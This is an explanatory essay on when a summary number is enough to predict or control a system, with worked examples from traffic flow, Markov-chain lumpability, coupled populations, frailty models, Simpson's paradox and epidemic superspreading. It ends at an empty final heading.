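# When Aggregate Metrics Are Enough to Predict or Control a System

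## What it means for a summary number to be enough

An aggregate metric is a single number that summarizes many parts of a system, such as the mean density of traffic in a city, the unemployment rate of a country, or the average score of an AI model over a thousand test questions. People rely on such numbers because they cannot follow every car, worker or answer. Often the number is enough to predict or control the system, but sometimes two systems with the same number go on to behave quite differently. Physicists, ecologists, economists and control engineers have all studied when each case occurs, mostly under different names.

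In physics, a microstate is the full description of every part of a system at one moment. For a gas of N molecules, Goldstein and Lebowitz's *On the (Boltzmann) Entropy of Nonequilibrium Systems* represents the microstate as a single point in a space of 6N dimensions, with six numbers for the position and motion of each molecule. Shalizi and Moore's *What Is a Macrostate?* defines a macrostate as the set of all microstates that share the same values of a few measured quantities. Any aggregate metric groups microstates in this way, and a great many microstates generally share each value. Hidden heterogeneity means the differences among the system's parts that the metric does not show.

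An average sometimes reveals the full makeup of a population. If there are only two types, scored 0 and 1, an average of 0.3 means that 30% are type 1 and the rest are type 0. With a third type, scored 2, the average is no longer enough, because an average of 1 could come from a population of all 1s or one that is half 0s and half 2s. *A stochastic version of the Price equation* makes this point about models of evolution, where an average trait can be projected over multiple generations without further assumptions only when there are two types.

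### Describing, predicting, controlling

*Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) sorts the uses of data into description, prediction and counterfactual prediction (working out what would happen if the world were different). Control depends on counterfactual prediction, because choosing an action means comparing what would happen under each option.

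A correctly measured average can hardly be wrong as a description, but it may not be enough for prediction. An aggregate is sufficient for prediction when also knowing the microstate would not improve the forecast of the chosen outcome. It is sufficient for control when a controller with access only to the aggregate can achieve and maintain the desired outcome, including for the parts that matter.

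A medical example from Hernán and colleagues shows that predicting an outcome well is different from knowing how to change it. An algorithm may predict very well which heart-failure patients will die within five years, and an earlier hospital stay may be one of its useful inputs. That does not mean hospitals should turn patients away. Hernán and colleagues make an exception for the board game Go. Its rules, unlike those of epidemics and economies, are fully known, so a program that predicts well can also work out where each possible move leads.

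Control theory has an exact version of the stronger demand. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, consider a controller that acts on a compressed record of everything it has observed and done. They give two conditions under which the controller loses nothing by the compression:

- The record and the chosen action together determine the expected reward.
- The record and the chosen action together determine the probabilities of the record's own next value.

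In both cases the full history must add no information. When the conditions hold, the best policy that uses only the record does as well as the best policy that uses the whole history. The words "and the chosen action" matter most, because a summary may predict its own future values perfectly while everyone behaves as usual, then fail as soon as a controller tries something new. A controller can sometimes do without these conditions by choosing a less ambitious goal, as the next example shows.

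### Two roads with the same average

Take two roads of equal length. On each, traffic moves freely up to a density of 30 vehicles per km, and every extra vehicle per km adds 60 vehicles per hour to the flow, which peaks at 1,800. Beyond 30, queues form and the flow falls in a straight line, reaching zero at 150 vehicles per km, when nothing moves. Writing k for the density:

- flow = 60 × k, for k up to 30
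- flow = 15 × (150 − k), for k from 30 to 150

When both roads have a density of 30, each carries 1,800 vehicles per hour, so the mean flow is 1,800. If all the vehicles move onto one road, the densities become 0 and 60, but the mean density is still 30. The empty road carries nothing and the crowded one carries 15 × 90 = 1,350, so the mean flow falls to 675. Someone watching only the mean density would miss this drop of more than 60%.

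The shape of the curve explains the loss. Draw a straight line from the point for the empty road to the point for the crowded one. Its midpoint sits above a density of 30 at a height of 675, which is the average of the two flows. The curve itself, at the same density, stands at 1,800, which is the flow at the average density. On any curve that bends downward, a line between two points runs below the curve or along it, so the average of the outputs can never exceed the output at the average. On a curve that bends upward the order reverses. This is Jensen's inequality, after the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen, who proved it in 1906. For a downward-bending function f:

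mean of f(x) ≤ f(mean of x)

The same effect occurs with body temperature. Denny (2019), in *Performance in a variable world*, describes an animal that spends half its time at 21°C and half at 31°C. Its average metabolic rate is lower than the rate at a steady 26°C, and swings between 16°C and 36°C lower it further. For smooth curves and modest variation, Denny's rule of thumb is that the gap is about half the curvature (the second derivative of the curve) times the variance. The rule does not apply to the two roads, because their curve has a sharp corner at 30, where no second derivative exists, but the flows can still be averaged directly. At a mean density of 30, the mean flow for any number of roads equals 1,800 minus 37.5 times the average distance of their densities from 30, so knowing that average distance is enough to correct the forecast.

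If flow rose by the same amount for every added vehicle, mean density would be enough to determine mean flow, because moving a vehicle from one road to the other would lower flow on the first by exactly as much as it raised flow on the second. The curve relating flow to density on each road has two straight pieces, so mean density fails to determine mean flow only when the roads are on different pieces. The table shows the lowest and highest mean flow that the two roads can have at a given mean density, over every way of dividing the vehicles between them.

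| Mean density (vehicles/km) | Lowest mean flow (vehicles/h) | Highest mean flow (vehicles/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 900 | 900 |
| 30 | 675 | 1,800 |
| 60 | 225 | 1,350 |
| 75 | 0 | 1,125 |
| 90 | 900 | 900 |

When the mean density of the two roads is 15 or less, neither road's density can exceed 30, even if that road holds all the vehicles. When the mean is 90 or more, neither road's density can fall below 30, because the other road can hold at most 150. In both ranges, the mean density is enough to predict the mean flow. Between 15 and 90, the same mean density allows a range of mean flows. At 75, that range extends down to zero, which occurs when one road is empty and the other is completely jammed.

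Longer observation with the same instrument does not narrow the range. Sosa and Betancourt (2026) prove in *Statistics in the Age of AI* that in general, if two states of the world produce data with exactly the same probabilities but differ in the quantity of interest, no estimation method can converge on the right answer in both, however much of that kind of data is collected. An estimate cannot be close to two separate values at once, so the probabilities of being close to each cannot both approach one. It can help to take a new kind of measurement, make a stronger assumption, ask a different question, or report a range like those in the table.

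A controller who sees only the mean density can still guarantee a mean flow of 900 vehicles per hour by holding that density at 15, however the traffic is split between the roads. This is half of the best possible flow, which the roads reach only at a density of 30 each. Holding the mean at 15 would not guarantee 900 vehicles per hour on each road, since one road might be empty.

The example is artificial, but its curve is close to one that traffic engineers use for single stretches of road. In *The Spatial Variability of Vehicle Densities as Determinant of Urban Network Capacity*, Mazloumian, Geroliminis and Helbing (2011) simulated a city centre whose road sections followed such a triangular curve, with standstill at 140 vehicles per km. At the same average density, traffic could be anywhere from free-flowing to gridlocked, depending on how unevenly the vehicles were spread. Detectors across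 Yokohama, however, had given a tidy city-wide curve.

### Enough for which outcome, over what time, under which actions

Whether mean density is a good summary therefore depends on what it is used for. It gives the exact number of vehicles on the two roads, but only sometimes gives the mean flow. *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (Palessandro, 2026) defines a sufficient description relative to the quantity to forecast, the number of time steps, and the sequence of outside conditions. Two microstates are equivalent if they produce the same values of that quantity at every step. Grouping equivalent microstates gives the coarsest description that still suffices, and changing any of the three choices can change the grouping.

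Whether a summary number is enough can depend as much on the time span as on the outcome being predicted. Shalizi and Moore consider a litre of gas at a fixed temperature. If someone measures its pressure and internal energy only once a year, one year's small deviations are useless for predicting the next year's. At intervals of a millisecond, the current energy predicts the next value very well, as their figures for argon below show.

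The mean density may also not be enough to specify an action. Suppose the roads stand at 0 and 60, and a planner wants to raise the mean density from 30 to 40. If the new vehicles enter the empty road, its density becomes 20 and the mean flow rises from 675 to 1,275. If they join the crowded road, its density becomes 80 and the mean flow drops to 525. Both actions raise the mean density by 10. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) explains that one intervention on the aggregate can correspond to several on the parts because many microstates share one aggregate value. This ambiguity would disappear if vehicles could enter only through the empty road.

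### Why so few numbers often suffice

Gases provide the best evidence for trusting aggregates. Shalizi and Moore note that for an ideal gas near equilibrium, the present pressure, volume and temperature predict their future values as well as any record of their past could. Engineers don't need to track individual molecules to predict these quantities.

One can also measure how much of a description's detail helps to forecast it. In a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature, pressure and number of molecules, internal energy is the only large-scale quantity that still fluctuates. Specifying it takes 33.3 bits of information, of which 28.9, or 87%, help predict its value a millisecond later. Specifying the microstate takes 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, of which only half help predict the microstate a nanosecond later. Over a millisecond, that share would fall to practically nothing. This comparison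 rates each description only by how well it forecasts itself, so it does not show that the energy is enough to forecast anything else about the argon.

A summary number can be enough largely because it covers so many particles. Balian estimates in *Incomplete descriptions and relevant entropies* that the relative fluctuations in such quantities are about one over the square root of the number of particles. For 10²⁰ molecules that is one part in ten billion, far below the error of any ordinary instrument. Goldstein and Lebowitz add that some microstates would make a gas behave bizarrely, for example by gathering in one half of its box, but that their share of all the microstates that look the same from outside shrinks exponentially with the number of molecules. The aggregate can therefore fail for some microstates, but the chance of encountering one is negligible.

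Detailed measurements also take resources, and they are often impossible to get. Balian points out that preparing a large system in a known microstate is impossible in practice. Measurements of single parts are also noisy, while independent errors largely cancel in an average. *Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems* (Wolpert, Grochow and colleagues, 2014) defines the best summary as the one that best balances accuracy about a chosen quantity against the resources needed for measurement and computation. By that standard, a slightly inaccurate aggregate can be better than a perfectly known microstate. The pattern is not limited to gases. *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (2013) compares theories in physics with many-parameter models from other sciences. In both, a few combinations of the microscopic parameters govern the observable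 behaviour, and forecasts succeed even when the individual parameters are very uncertain.

### How equal summaries come to have different futures

In the spin echo experiment that Balian describes, however, the aggregate is zero and the future depends entirely on the individual tiny magnets, or spins, in a sample. The sample contains a huge number of spins, all pointing the same way at the start. A magnetic field makes them rotate, some faster than others because the field differs slightly from place to place. They fan out until they point in every direction and the total magnetization is zero. The experimenter then applies a brief pulse that flips each spin, so that those that were ahead are now behind by the same angle. After a second wait, as long as the first, the fast spins have caught up and the total magnetization returns.

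A sample whose spins really did point at random would also have a total magnetization of zero, but the same pulse would not restore any magnetization. Without the pulse, the total would stay at zero in both samples, and its current value would be enough to predict that. It is inadequate only when the pulse is one of the possible actions. *Information in statistical physics* attributes the difference to a hidden correlation in the first sample between each spin's direction and the strength of the field at its location, which is still present when the total is zero.

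The argument from typical microstates covers systems that reach their state by chance mixing, as the gas does, but the spins reached theirs through a particular history that affected every part. Both systems have an enormous number of parts, so size alone doesn't make a summary number enough. A city at rush hour and an economy after ten years of one policy also have histories, so the argument may not cover them either.

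A system's history can sometimes be replaced by one more number. A ferromagnet, such as a piece of iron, shows hysteresis, which means that its response to a magnetic field depends on the fields it was exposed to before. The same field can therefore produce a different magnetization when the field is rising than when it is falling. Shalizi and Moore observe that the current field and the current magnetization together can stand in for the whole past record. They prove that some addition of this kind always exists in principle, but note that there is no guarantee an instrument can measure it. Finding out whether a given aggregate needs one takes data, and the usual first step is to check whether the aggregate follows a law of its own.

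## When a summary follows its own law

A forecaster can sometimes predict an aggregate from its own readings, without looking at the parts. This works when the aggregate is closed, meaning its next value depends only on its present value and on outside inputs. The exact condition for closure comes from the theory of Markov chains. A Markov chain is a system that moves between states in steps, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Many systems fit this description if the list of states is detailed enough. But as Shalizi and Moore point out, a summary of a Markov chain is generally not a Markov chain itself, because leaving out details can make the past relevant again.

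### An exact condition

Suppose we group the states of a Markov chain by their value on some aggregate metric. In *Finite Markov Chains*, Kemeny and Snell (1976) call the chain lumpable if the sequence of groups it visits is itself a Markov chain, with the same transition probabilities wherever it starts. They prove that this happens exactly when, for any groups A and B, every state in A has the same total probability of moving into B in one step. The states in A may differ in how they divide that probability among the states in B.

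If the condition holds, knowing the exact state as well as the current group doesn't help predict the next group. Otherwise, some group contains two states that lead to different forecasts, and no single forecast for that group can be right for both.

Kemeny and Snell's example is the weather in the Land of Oz, where every day is rainy, nice or snowy. Dartmouth College's *Lecture 21 Math 20* (2014) gives the probabilities:

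| Today | Rain tomorrow | Nice tomorrow | Snow tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Nice | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Snow | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Someone who cares only about good and bad weather can group rain and snow together as bad. The probability that the next day is nice is 1/4 after either rain or snow, so the condition holds. In the grouped chain, bad weather turns nice with probability 1/4, and nice weather always turns bad. Knowing the full record of past rain and snow would not improve this forecast.

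Grouping nice and snowy days together instead would not work, even for a forecaster who cares only about rain, because the chance of rain tomorrow is 1/2 after a nice day but 1/4 after a snowy one. A forecaster who knows only that today is not rainy can't tell which probability applies.

The condition has a matrix form that is convenient for larger chains. Each row lists one state's total probability of moving to each group. The chain is lumpable if and only if replacing each row with the average of the rows in its group leaves the matrix unchanged. *Lumpability and Commutativity of Markov Processes* (Tian and Kannan, 2006) extends this test to continuous time, with rates in place of probabilities. If a controller can alter the probabilities, the condition must hold under every available action.

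### Fast within groups, slow between them

Few real systems meet the condition exactly, but many come close after a short time. In *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, Ando and Simon (1961) studied "nearly decomposable" systems, whose parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between them. Such a system behaves approximately like a set of independent groups combined with a smaller system that has one variable per group.

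Suppose two towns, West and East, each have an inner and an outer district. Every day, 30% of the people in each district move to the other district of their own town. Only the inner districts touch, and each day 0.2% of the people in each inner district cross to the other town. At the start, 1,000 people live in West and nobody lives in East. About two people cross on the first day if everyone starts in West's inner district, but nobody does if everyone starts in the outer one. West's total is 1,000 in both cases, so the towns' totals alone do not determine how many people cross.

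Within each town, however, the daily moves cut any imbalance between the districts to about 40% of its previous size. After five days, only about 1% of it is left. From then on, close to half of each town's people live in the inner district wherever they started, so about 0.1% of each town's total crosses per day. The totals now follow their own law:

West tomorrow = 0.999 × West today + 0.001 × East today

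The starting positions still have a small effect. West ends up with about three more people if everyone began in the outer district, because fewer of them crossed in the first few days. If crossing were ten times as common, the difference would be about 33 people.

Under this law, the gap between the two towns halves roughly every 350 days, and after about six years only 1% of it remains. The town totals are therefore both useful and nearly sufficient on timescales between about five days and six years. Outside this range, different things happen at each end:

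- Before the districts have settled, a forecast of the next day's crossings needs the district figures as well as the totals.
- For forecasts more than about six years ahead, even the totals are of little use, because each town will hold about 500 people however they are divided today.

For about a week after the districts settle, the totals barely move, and each town looks isolated and in equilibrium. Ando and Simon used this to justify the common practice in economics of studying one market at a time and ignoring its weak links to the others. The links matter later, but mostly through the totals. *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture* (2025) quotes Simon's later formulation that in the long run each component depends on the others "in only an aggregate way".

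The theorem guarantees any desired accuracy if the links between groups are weak enough, but it is harder to say how weak they must be. According to *Severability of mesoscale components and local time scales in dynamical networks* (2020), the answer can depend on every probability inside the groups, so applying the theorem requires full knowledge of the dynamics. *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) relates the error to both the strongest link between groups and how firmly each group holds together. A group's internal links matter because a group that almost splits in two settles slowly. If only 0.3% of people changed districts each day, West's districts would take many months to even out, and the period in which the totals suffice would largely disappear.

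Outside disturbances can also prevent an aggregate from following its own law. If events drew crowds into the inner district at irregular intervals of a day or two, the districts would never have the five days they need to mix, and the number of people crossing would keep depending on when the last event took place. The speed of mixing therefore has to be compared with how often disturbances occur, as well as with how fast the aggregate changes.

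### Building a macrostate from forecasts

Lumpability and near-decomposability both start from known probabilities and a proposed grouping. Shalizi and Moore work in the other direction, from a record of observations to the grouping that forecasts them best. Their procedure can be set out in four steps:

1. Choose which quantities to observe and predict.
2. Consider every possible history of those quantities, and put two histories in the same class if they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow.
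3. Compare these classes with the present readings. If histories that end in the same reading belong to different classes, look for another variable that separates them.
4. Stop when the present readings, including any new variables, forecast as well as the whole history would.

The variables at the end of this process define a macrostate in a stronger sense than a set of microstates with equal readings, because they form a Markov chain and no other use of the same observations gives better forecasts. Shalizi and Moore also prove that a given choice of quantities has a single coarsest set of classes with this property.

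To apply the procedure to the rain record from Oz, suppose an observer records only whether it rained each day. On the first day without rain, nice weather and snow are equally likely, so the chance of rain the next day is halfway between 1/2, the chance after nice weather, and 1/4, the chance after snow. On the second day without rain, snow is four times as likely as nice weather, since one nice day never follows another, and the chance of rain falls. Histories with the same number of days since the last rain therefore belong to the same class.

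| Days since the last rain | Chance of rain tomorrow |
|---|---|
| 0 (raining today) | 50.0% |
| 1 | 37.5% |
| 2 | 30.0% |
| 3 | 32.1% |
| 4 | 31.6% |
| Many | 31.7% |

The observer can complete the record by counting the days since the last rain, which needs no new instrument, or by noting whether it is snowing, after which earlier days don't improve the forecast. Even if the count stops at three, it is almost as good as a full history, because the forecasts hardly change after that.

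Sometimes the comparison in the third step shows that the readings contain too much detail. Shalizi and Moore describe liquid crystals made of rod-shaped molecules that are the same at both ends. An instrument that recorded which way each rod pointed would give one of two opposite readings by chance. Merging the opposite readings would simplify the record without making its forecasts worse.

The procedure does not guarantee a short list of variables. In a spin glass, a magnetic material with conflicting forces between its spins, the spins can settle into a vast number of arrangements, some lasting only briefly and others for geological ages. To remove the effects of history, a physicist has to track the probability of each arrangement the spins can reach, which gives a closed description with too many variables to be a useful summary.

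### Two practical tests

One way to check an aggregate without knowing the underlying probabilities is the matched-aggregate test. The analyst takes cases with the same aggregate value but different microstates, exposes them to the same outside conditions, and compares the outcomes. A single reliable difference shows that the aggregate does not suffice for that outcome. Agreement is weaker evidence that it does suffice, because the analyst may not have tried the microstates that would produce a difference.

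This test also gives a minimum error for forecasts based on the aggregate alone. If two matched cases have outcomes that differ by d, any such forecast will be off by at least d/2 for at least one of them. The two roads with a mean density of 30 vehicles per km could carry 1,800 and 675 vehicles per hour on average, so any single estimate of their flow from mean density is off by at least 562.5 vehicles per hour for one of them. When chance affects the outcomes, the analyst has to compare many runs of each case, because even identical microstates would give varying results.

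The history test checks whether past values of the aggregate improve a forecast that already uses the present value. It needs only a long record, so it suits systems that nobody can set to a chosen starting state. Hysteresis in a magnet or a road network is a visible failure of this test. But even a closed aggregate can fail if its readings are noisy, because earlier readings then help to estimate the present value. An unrecorded outside influence, such as the season, can have a similar effect.

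#### A population with two communities

*From Microscopic Heterogeneity to Macroscopic Complexity in the Contrarian Voter Model* (Banisch, 2014) applies both ideas to a model simple enough to solve exactly. Each of N people holds one of two opinions, red or blue. At every step, one person chosen at random meets a second person. The first usually adopts the second's opinion, but with a small probability p adopts the opposite of it. The aggregate is k, the number of people who hold the red opinion.

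If everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, k is closed. It rises by one when a blue person turns red, which happens either by copying a red person or by opposing another blue one. The probability of a rise is

[(1 − p) × (N − k) × k + p × (N − k) × (N − k − 1)] / [N × (N − 1)]

This formula depends only on k and the constants N and p. With 100 people, there are about 10³⁰ possible arrangements of opinions, but an observer can forecast k with a chain of 101 states.

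Now suppose the 100 people form two communities of 50, any pair from different communities is 100 times less likely to meet than a pair from the same community, and p is 1%. A count of 50 could mean that each community is evenly split or that one is entirely red and the other entirely blue. Under Banisch's rules, the chance that k rises to 51 at the next step is about 25% in the evenly split case but about 1% in the polarized case, where almost every meeting is between people who already agree. That chance therefore depends on how opinions are distributed between the communities, as well as on the count.

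Kemeny and Snell's condition fails for k but holds for the pair of counts, one for each community. That pair has 51 × 51 = 2,601 possible values, far fewer than 10³⁰. The observer needs a second count but does not have to follow individuals.

Banisch also calculated how much information one or two past values of k add about its next value once the present value is known. It is zero when all pairs are equally likely to meet, and clearly positive when the communities are weakly linked. It is also zero when p is 1/2, however weakly linked the communities are, because each person then ends up with a random opinion regardless of whom they meet. It is fairly small when p is very small, probably because opinions then change so rarely that there is little to forecast. A history test on data from such a period could make k look nearly closed, although evenly split communities would still behave very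 differently from polarized ones.

Uneven contact does not always matter this much. In simulations of 100 people with p at 0.5%, Banisch found that a random network gave nearly the same long-run distribution of k as full mixing. A ring, where people meet only their neighbours, gave the largest departure, and total agreement almost never occurred there. The departures arose in networks where clusters could reach their own local consensus. How people's contacts differed affected the long-run behaviour of k more than whether they differed at all.

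#### Heat with the same starting measurements

Past values don't help if the record starts when the hidden difference matters. *Discovering Hidden Predictive States in Kinetic Transport* (Zhu, 2026) gives an exact example with a simulated flow of heat. Energy along a line is divided among three populations. One moves right at a fixed speed, one moves left at the same speed, and one stays still. Collisions gradually return the three to fixed proportions. Physicists commonly describe such a system by its energy, which determines the temperature, and by its heat flux, the net flow of energy past each point.

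Zhu set up two versions with the same energy and the same heat flux at every point on the line. The first version had more moving energy than the second in some places and less in others, and stationary energy made up the difference. The extra moving energy was split equally between leftward and rightward movement, so it did not change the flux. The moving energy then spread out while the stationary energy stayed in place, and the temperatures of the two versions diverged.

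The difference in energy initially grew with the square of time. Energy at a point changes only through the flux, and the fluxes began equal, so a difference in flux had to build up first. Zhu's numerical fit gave an exponent of 1.9998, and the theoretical value is 2. No forecast that starts from the energy and flux alone can be right for both versions. Measuring the two quantities at a finer scale would not help, because they start out identical everywhere. A model with memory would not help either if its record begins when the experiment does.

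Adding one more quantity at each point is enough to close the description. This quantity is the sum over the three populations of energy times squared velocity, which measures how much of the energy is moving in either direction. In a version of the model without the stationary population, all the energy moves at the same speed, so this sum is a fixed multiple of the energy, and energy and flux are sufficient.

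Zhu also tested a larger simulation with 32 populations, forecasting energy and flux from combinations of variables learned by computer. When Zhu removed one important combination, the error rose from 0.05% to 8.2%. Refitting the dynamics of the remaining variables lowered it only to 5.4%, so most of the error came from missing information rather than poor fitting. Both simulations concern linear dynamics close to equilibrium, so they show how energy and flux can fail as a summary, but not that any particular material has such a hidden variable.

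### How much depends on the question

The weather in Oz shows that a closed aggregate may answer one question and not another. Knowing only whether today is good or bad is enough to forecast future good and bad days as well as the full weather record would allow, but it is a poor guide to whether it will rain. After a bad day, the chance of rain the next day is 1/2 if the bad day was rainy and 1/4 if it was snowy.

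Shalizi and Moore draw the same distinction for fluids. A physicist needs a map of local densities to forecast the density at each place, but a few overall quantities are often enough to forecast totals for the whole fluid. Both descriptions are correct. The observer chooses which quantities to predict, and the system's dynamics then determine which distinctions between microstates matter. If an aggregate is not sufficient, the observer can make it so only by choosing different quantities to predict.

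The number of variables needed also depends on the required accuracy. In the simulation with 32 populations, Zhu's learned model needed 16 variables to forecast energy and flux to within 1%, and 24 to within 0.1%. When Zhu also required the variables to forecast their own future values accurately, the numbers rose to 24 and 32, so the stricter tolerance allowed no simplification. Accurate forecasts of an outcome therefore don't prove that the variables used form a closed description.

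A forecaster may need different variables at different times, even for the same question. Palessandro constructs a system with a display that copies one hidden number at each step. To forecast the next two readings, an observer needs the two hidden numbers that the display will copy next, and this pair changes at every step. If the display copies the numbers in order, the observer can tell in advance when each one will matter. In another version, an unlimited computation selects the numbers, and no algorithm can determine for every hidden number whether it will ever matter. This impossibility requires an infinite system. In a finite deterministic system with known rules, an exhaustive search would eventually give the answer, although it might take longer than anyone could wait.

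## Why a mixed population behaves unlike its average member

A group's current headcount may not be enough to predict its next one, even when the people in the group never change or influence one another. Suppose a group starts with 1,000 people. Half of them each have a 0.1 probability of leaving at each step, and the other half have a 0.5 probability. On average, 50 low-risk people and 250 high-risk people leave at the first step, so the exit rate is 0.30. The people who stay are mostly low-risk, so the exit rate keeps falling.

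| Step | Low-risk people present | High-risk people present | Exit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 450 | 250 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 405 | 125 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 365 | 63 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 194 | 1 | 0.10 |

If the exit rate stayed at its initial value, about 28 people would remain after ten steps, but on average about 175 do. Kemeny and Snell's condition fails for the headcount because a group of 500 could contain any mix of the two types. The condition holds when each type is counted separately.

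The size of each fall depends on the spread of the exit probabilities. Among those who stay, the mean exit probability is lower by the variance divided by one minus the old mean. At the first step the variance is 0.04, and 0.30 − 0.04/0.70 gives the second rate of 0.24. Vaupel and Missov (2014), in *Unobserved population heterogeneity*, give the version for continuous time. It uses the hazard, which is the rate of exit per unit of time among those still present:

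change in population hazard = average change in individual hazards − variance of individual hazards

Variance is never negative, so selection can only lower the population hazard. The mean and variance of the individual hazards determine the next value of the population hazard, but not necessarily the one after, because the variance also changes as people leave. With two known types of people, the current population hazard is enough to determine the mix and therefore the later values. With three known types, the mean and variance together are enough. With four or more, groups that have the same mean and variance can still diverge later.

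### Survivors are not a fair sample

Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, trace several misleading trends to this kind of selection. Former prisoners are less likely to reoffend the longer they have been free. They may be gradually reforming, but the same decline would occur if some had a constant high risk and others a constant low one, because the high-risk people would tend to reoffend early. Divorce rates rise in the first years of marriage and then fall. A model in which 95% of couples face a steadily rising risk and 5% never divorce can produce that pattern, even though no couple's risk ever falls.

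Demographers often describe such differences with a number called frailty, which multiplies a person's risk at every age. Someone with a frailty of 1.5 always has a hazard 50% above the baseline. The population hazard is then the baseline hazard times the average frailty of the survivors. If frailty starts with a mean of 1 and follows a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities, the result is a short formula that Vaupel and Missov credit to a 1979 paper by Vaupel, Manton and Stallard:

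population hazard = baseline hazard / (1 + σ² × H)

Here σ² is the variance of frailty at the start, and H is the cumulative hazard, the total of the baseline hazard up to the present age. The formula follows in three steps:

1. A person with frailty z survives with probability e^(−zH).
2. The starting distribution of frailty is proportional to z^(1/σ² − 1) × e^(−z/σ²). Multiplying it by the survival probability gives the distribution among survivors, which is proportional to z^(1/σ² − 1) × e^(−z(1/σ² + H)).
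3. This is another gamma distribution, and its mean is 1/(1 + σ²H).

Suppose the baseline hazard is a constant 0.1 per year and σ² is 1. After 10 years, H is 1 and the population hazard has halved to 0.05. After 30 years, the population hazard is 0.025. After 50 years, 17% of the population is still alive, compared with less than 1% if everyone had a frailty of 1.

In this example the population hazard is a closed aggregate despite the hidden heterogeneity. It falls at a rate of σ² times its own square, so a forecaster who knows σ² needs only the present hazard to predict later ones. The rate takes this form because the standard deviation of gamma frailty among survivors stays in fixed proportion to its mean.

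### Forecasting a trend without knowing its cause

Finding out whether selection explains a trend is harder than calculating selection's effects. *Unobserved Heterogeneity*, course notes from 2017, explains that population data alone cannot separate selection from change in individuals. A flat population hazard could come from identical people whose risk never changes. It could also come from people whose frailty follows a gamma distribution and whose own risks grow exponentially, if deaths among the frail exactly offset that growth.

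Both explanations predict the same flat rate while conditions stay the same, but they can predict different effects from an intervention. In one of Vaupel and Yashin's examples, half of a cohort is frail, with death rates 2.5 times those of the robust half. Medical progress then halves everyone's death rate before age 24. More frail people now reach that age, so the death rate just after it is about 11% higher than it would have been without the progress. Nobody's own risk after 24 has risen, but the figures make it look as if care for older people has worsened.

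Selection can also hide where an intervention would have the most effect. Vaupel and Yashin describe a model in which healthy people fall ill at a constant rate and ill people die at a higher rate. Keeping ill people alive longer raises their share of the population, which offsets much of the fall in their death rate. In a numerical example, halving the death rate of the ill hardly changes the population's long-run death rate, while halving the rate at which people fall ill cuts it by 30%. Halving the death rate of the ill still lets them live longer, but this benefit barely shows in the overall death rate.

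Random assignment doesn't remove the problem. Balan and Putter (2020), in *A tutorial on frailty models*, simulated 10,000 people with two independent risk factors, each of which multiplied the hazard by about 2.7 per unit. When they left one factor out of the analysis, the estimated multiplier for the other dropped to 2.0, and that factor's effect seemed to weaken over time. Among survivors, people with a high value of one factor tended to have a low value of the other. In a clinical trial, the treatment could be one of these factors. Randomization makes the treated and untreated groups alike on average at the start, but the survivors in each group may differ later.

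Selection has little effect when few people have left. With σ² equal to 1 and a cumulative hazard of 0.01, about 1% of the population has left, and the population hazard is about 1% below the baseline.

### Simpson's paradox

Selection changes each subgroup's share of the population over time. Comparing two groups at the same moment can also mislead when their subgroups make up different shares of each group. In Simpson's paradox, an association in the whole population disappears or reverses within every subgroup, or appears only within the subgroups.

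The best-known example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973, which *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding* (Dong, Cai and Zhao) examines in detail. The university admitted about 44% of male applicants and about 35% of female applicants. But most departments showed no significant bias against women, and a few admitted women at a higher rate than men. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

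The right figures to use depend on the question. Departments made the decisions, so the department figures are the better guide to whether admissions staff favoured men. The university-wide figures show the overall relationship between an applicant's sex and their chance of admission, including any effect of sex on the choice of department.

Dong and colleagues also give an invented example from evolution, in which the arithmetic is easier to follow:

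| | Selfish individuals | Offspring each | Altruistic individuals | Offspring each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 200 | 4 | 800 | 3 |
| Group B | 800 | 2 | 200 | 1 |
| Both groups | 1,000 | 2.4 | 1,000 | 2.6 |

Selfish individuals have one more offspring than altruists in each group, but altruists have more on average because 80% of them live in group A, where everyone reproduces faster. If each type were split evenly between the groups, selfish individuals would average 3 offspring and altruists 2.

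The overall averages are also a poor guide to later generations. Suppose offspring replace their parents, stay in the same group and reproduce at the same rates. The selfish share of the whole population falls from 50% to 48% and then to 46%. It then rises, reaching 54% by the fifth generation of offspring, because group A soon makes up nearly the whole population and the selfish share within that group keeps growing.

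### Equal means with different risks

Epidemiologists often summarize the spread of a disease by its reproduction number, the mean number of people each infected person infects. *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence* (Lloyd-Smith et al., 2005) points out that this mean can hide large differences in infectiousness. During the SARS epidemic, for example, some people infected unusually many others.

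Suppose one infected person arrives in a large population without immunity, and the reproduction number is 1.5. Let q be the probability that the outbreak dies out. If the first person infects n others, each of them starts a chain of infection that dies out with probability q, so all n chains die out with probability q^n. Therefore q must equal the average of q^n over all possible values of n.

If everyone is equally infectious, n follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for a count of independent chance events. The condition becomes

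q = e^(−1.5 × (1 − q))

The relevant solution is about 0.42. If infectiousness instead varies from person to person according to a gamma distribution, n follows a negative binomial distribution. This has a second parameter, k, which is small when infectiousness is very uneven, and the condition becomes

q = (1 + 1.5 × (1 − q) / k)^(−k)

With k at 0.16, the probability q that the outbreak dies out is about 0.90, because about 69% of infected people infect nobody, compared with 22% in the Poisson case.

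The mean is still enough to forecast the expected number of new cases, which grows by a factor of 1.5 each generation under both distributions. Because fewer outbreaks take hold when infectiousness is uneven, those that do must be larger on average, and after many generations they are almost six times as large. The mean also predicts the risk of an outbreak better as cases accumulate. If 50 infected people arrive separately, the chance that all their chains of transmission die out is below 1%, even with k at 0.16.

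### Repeated attempts at the same tasks

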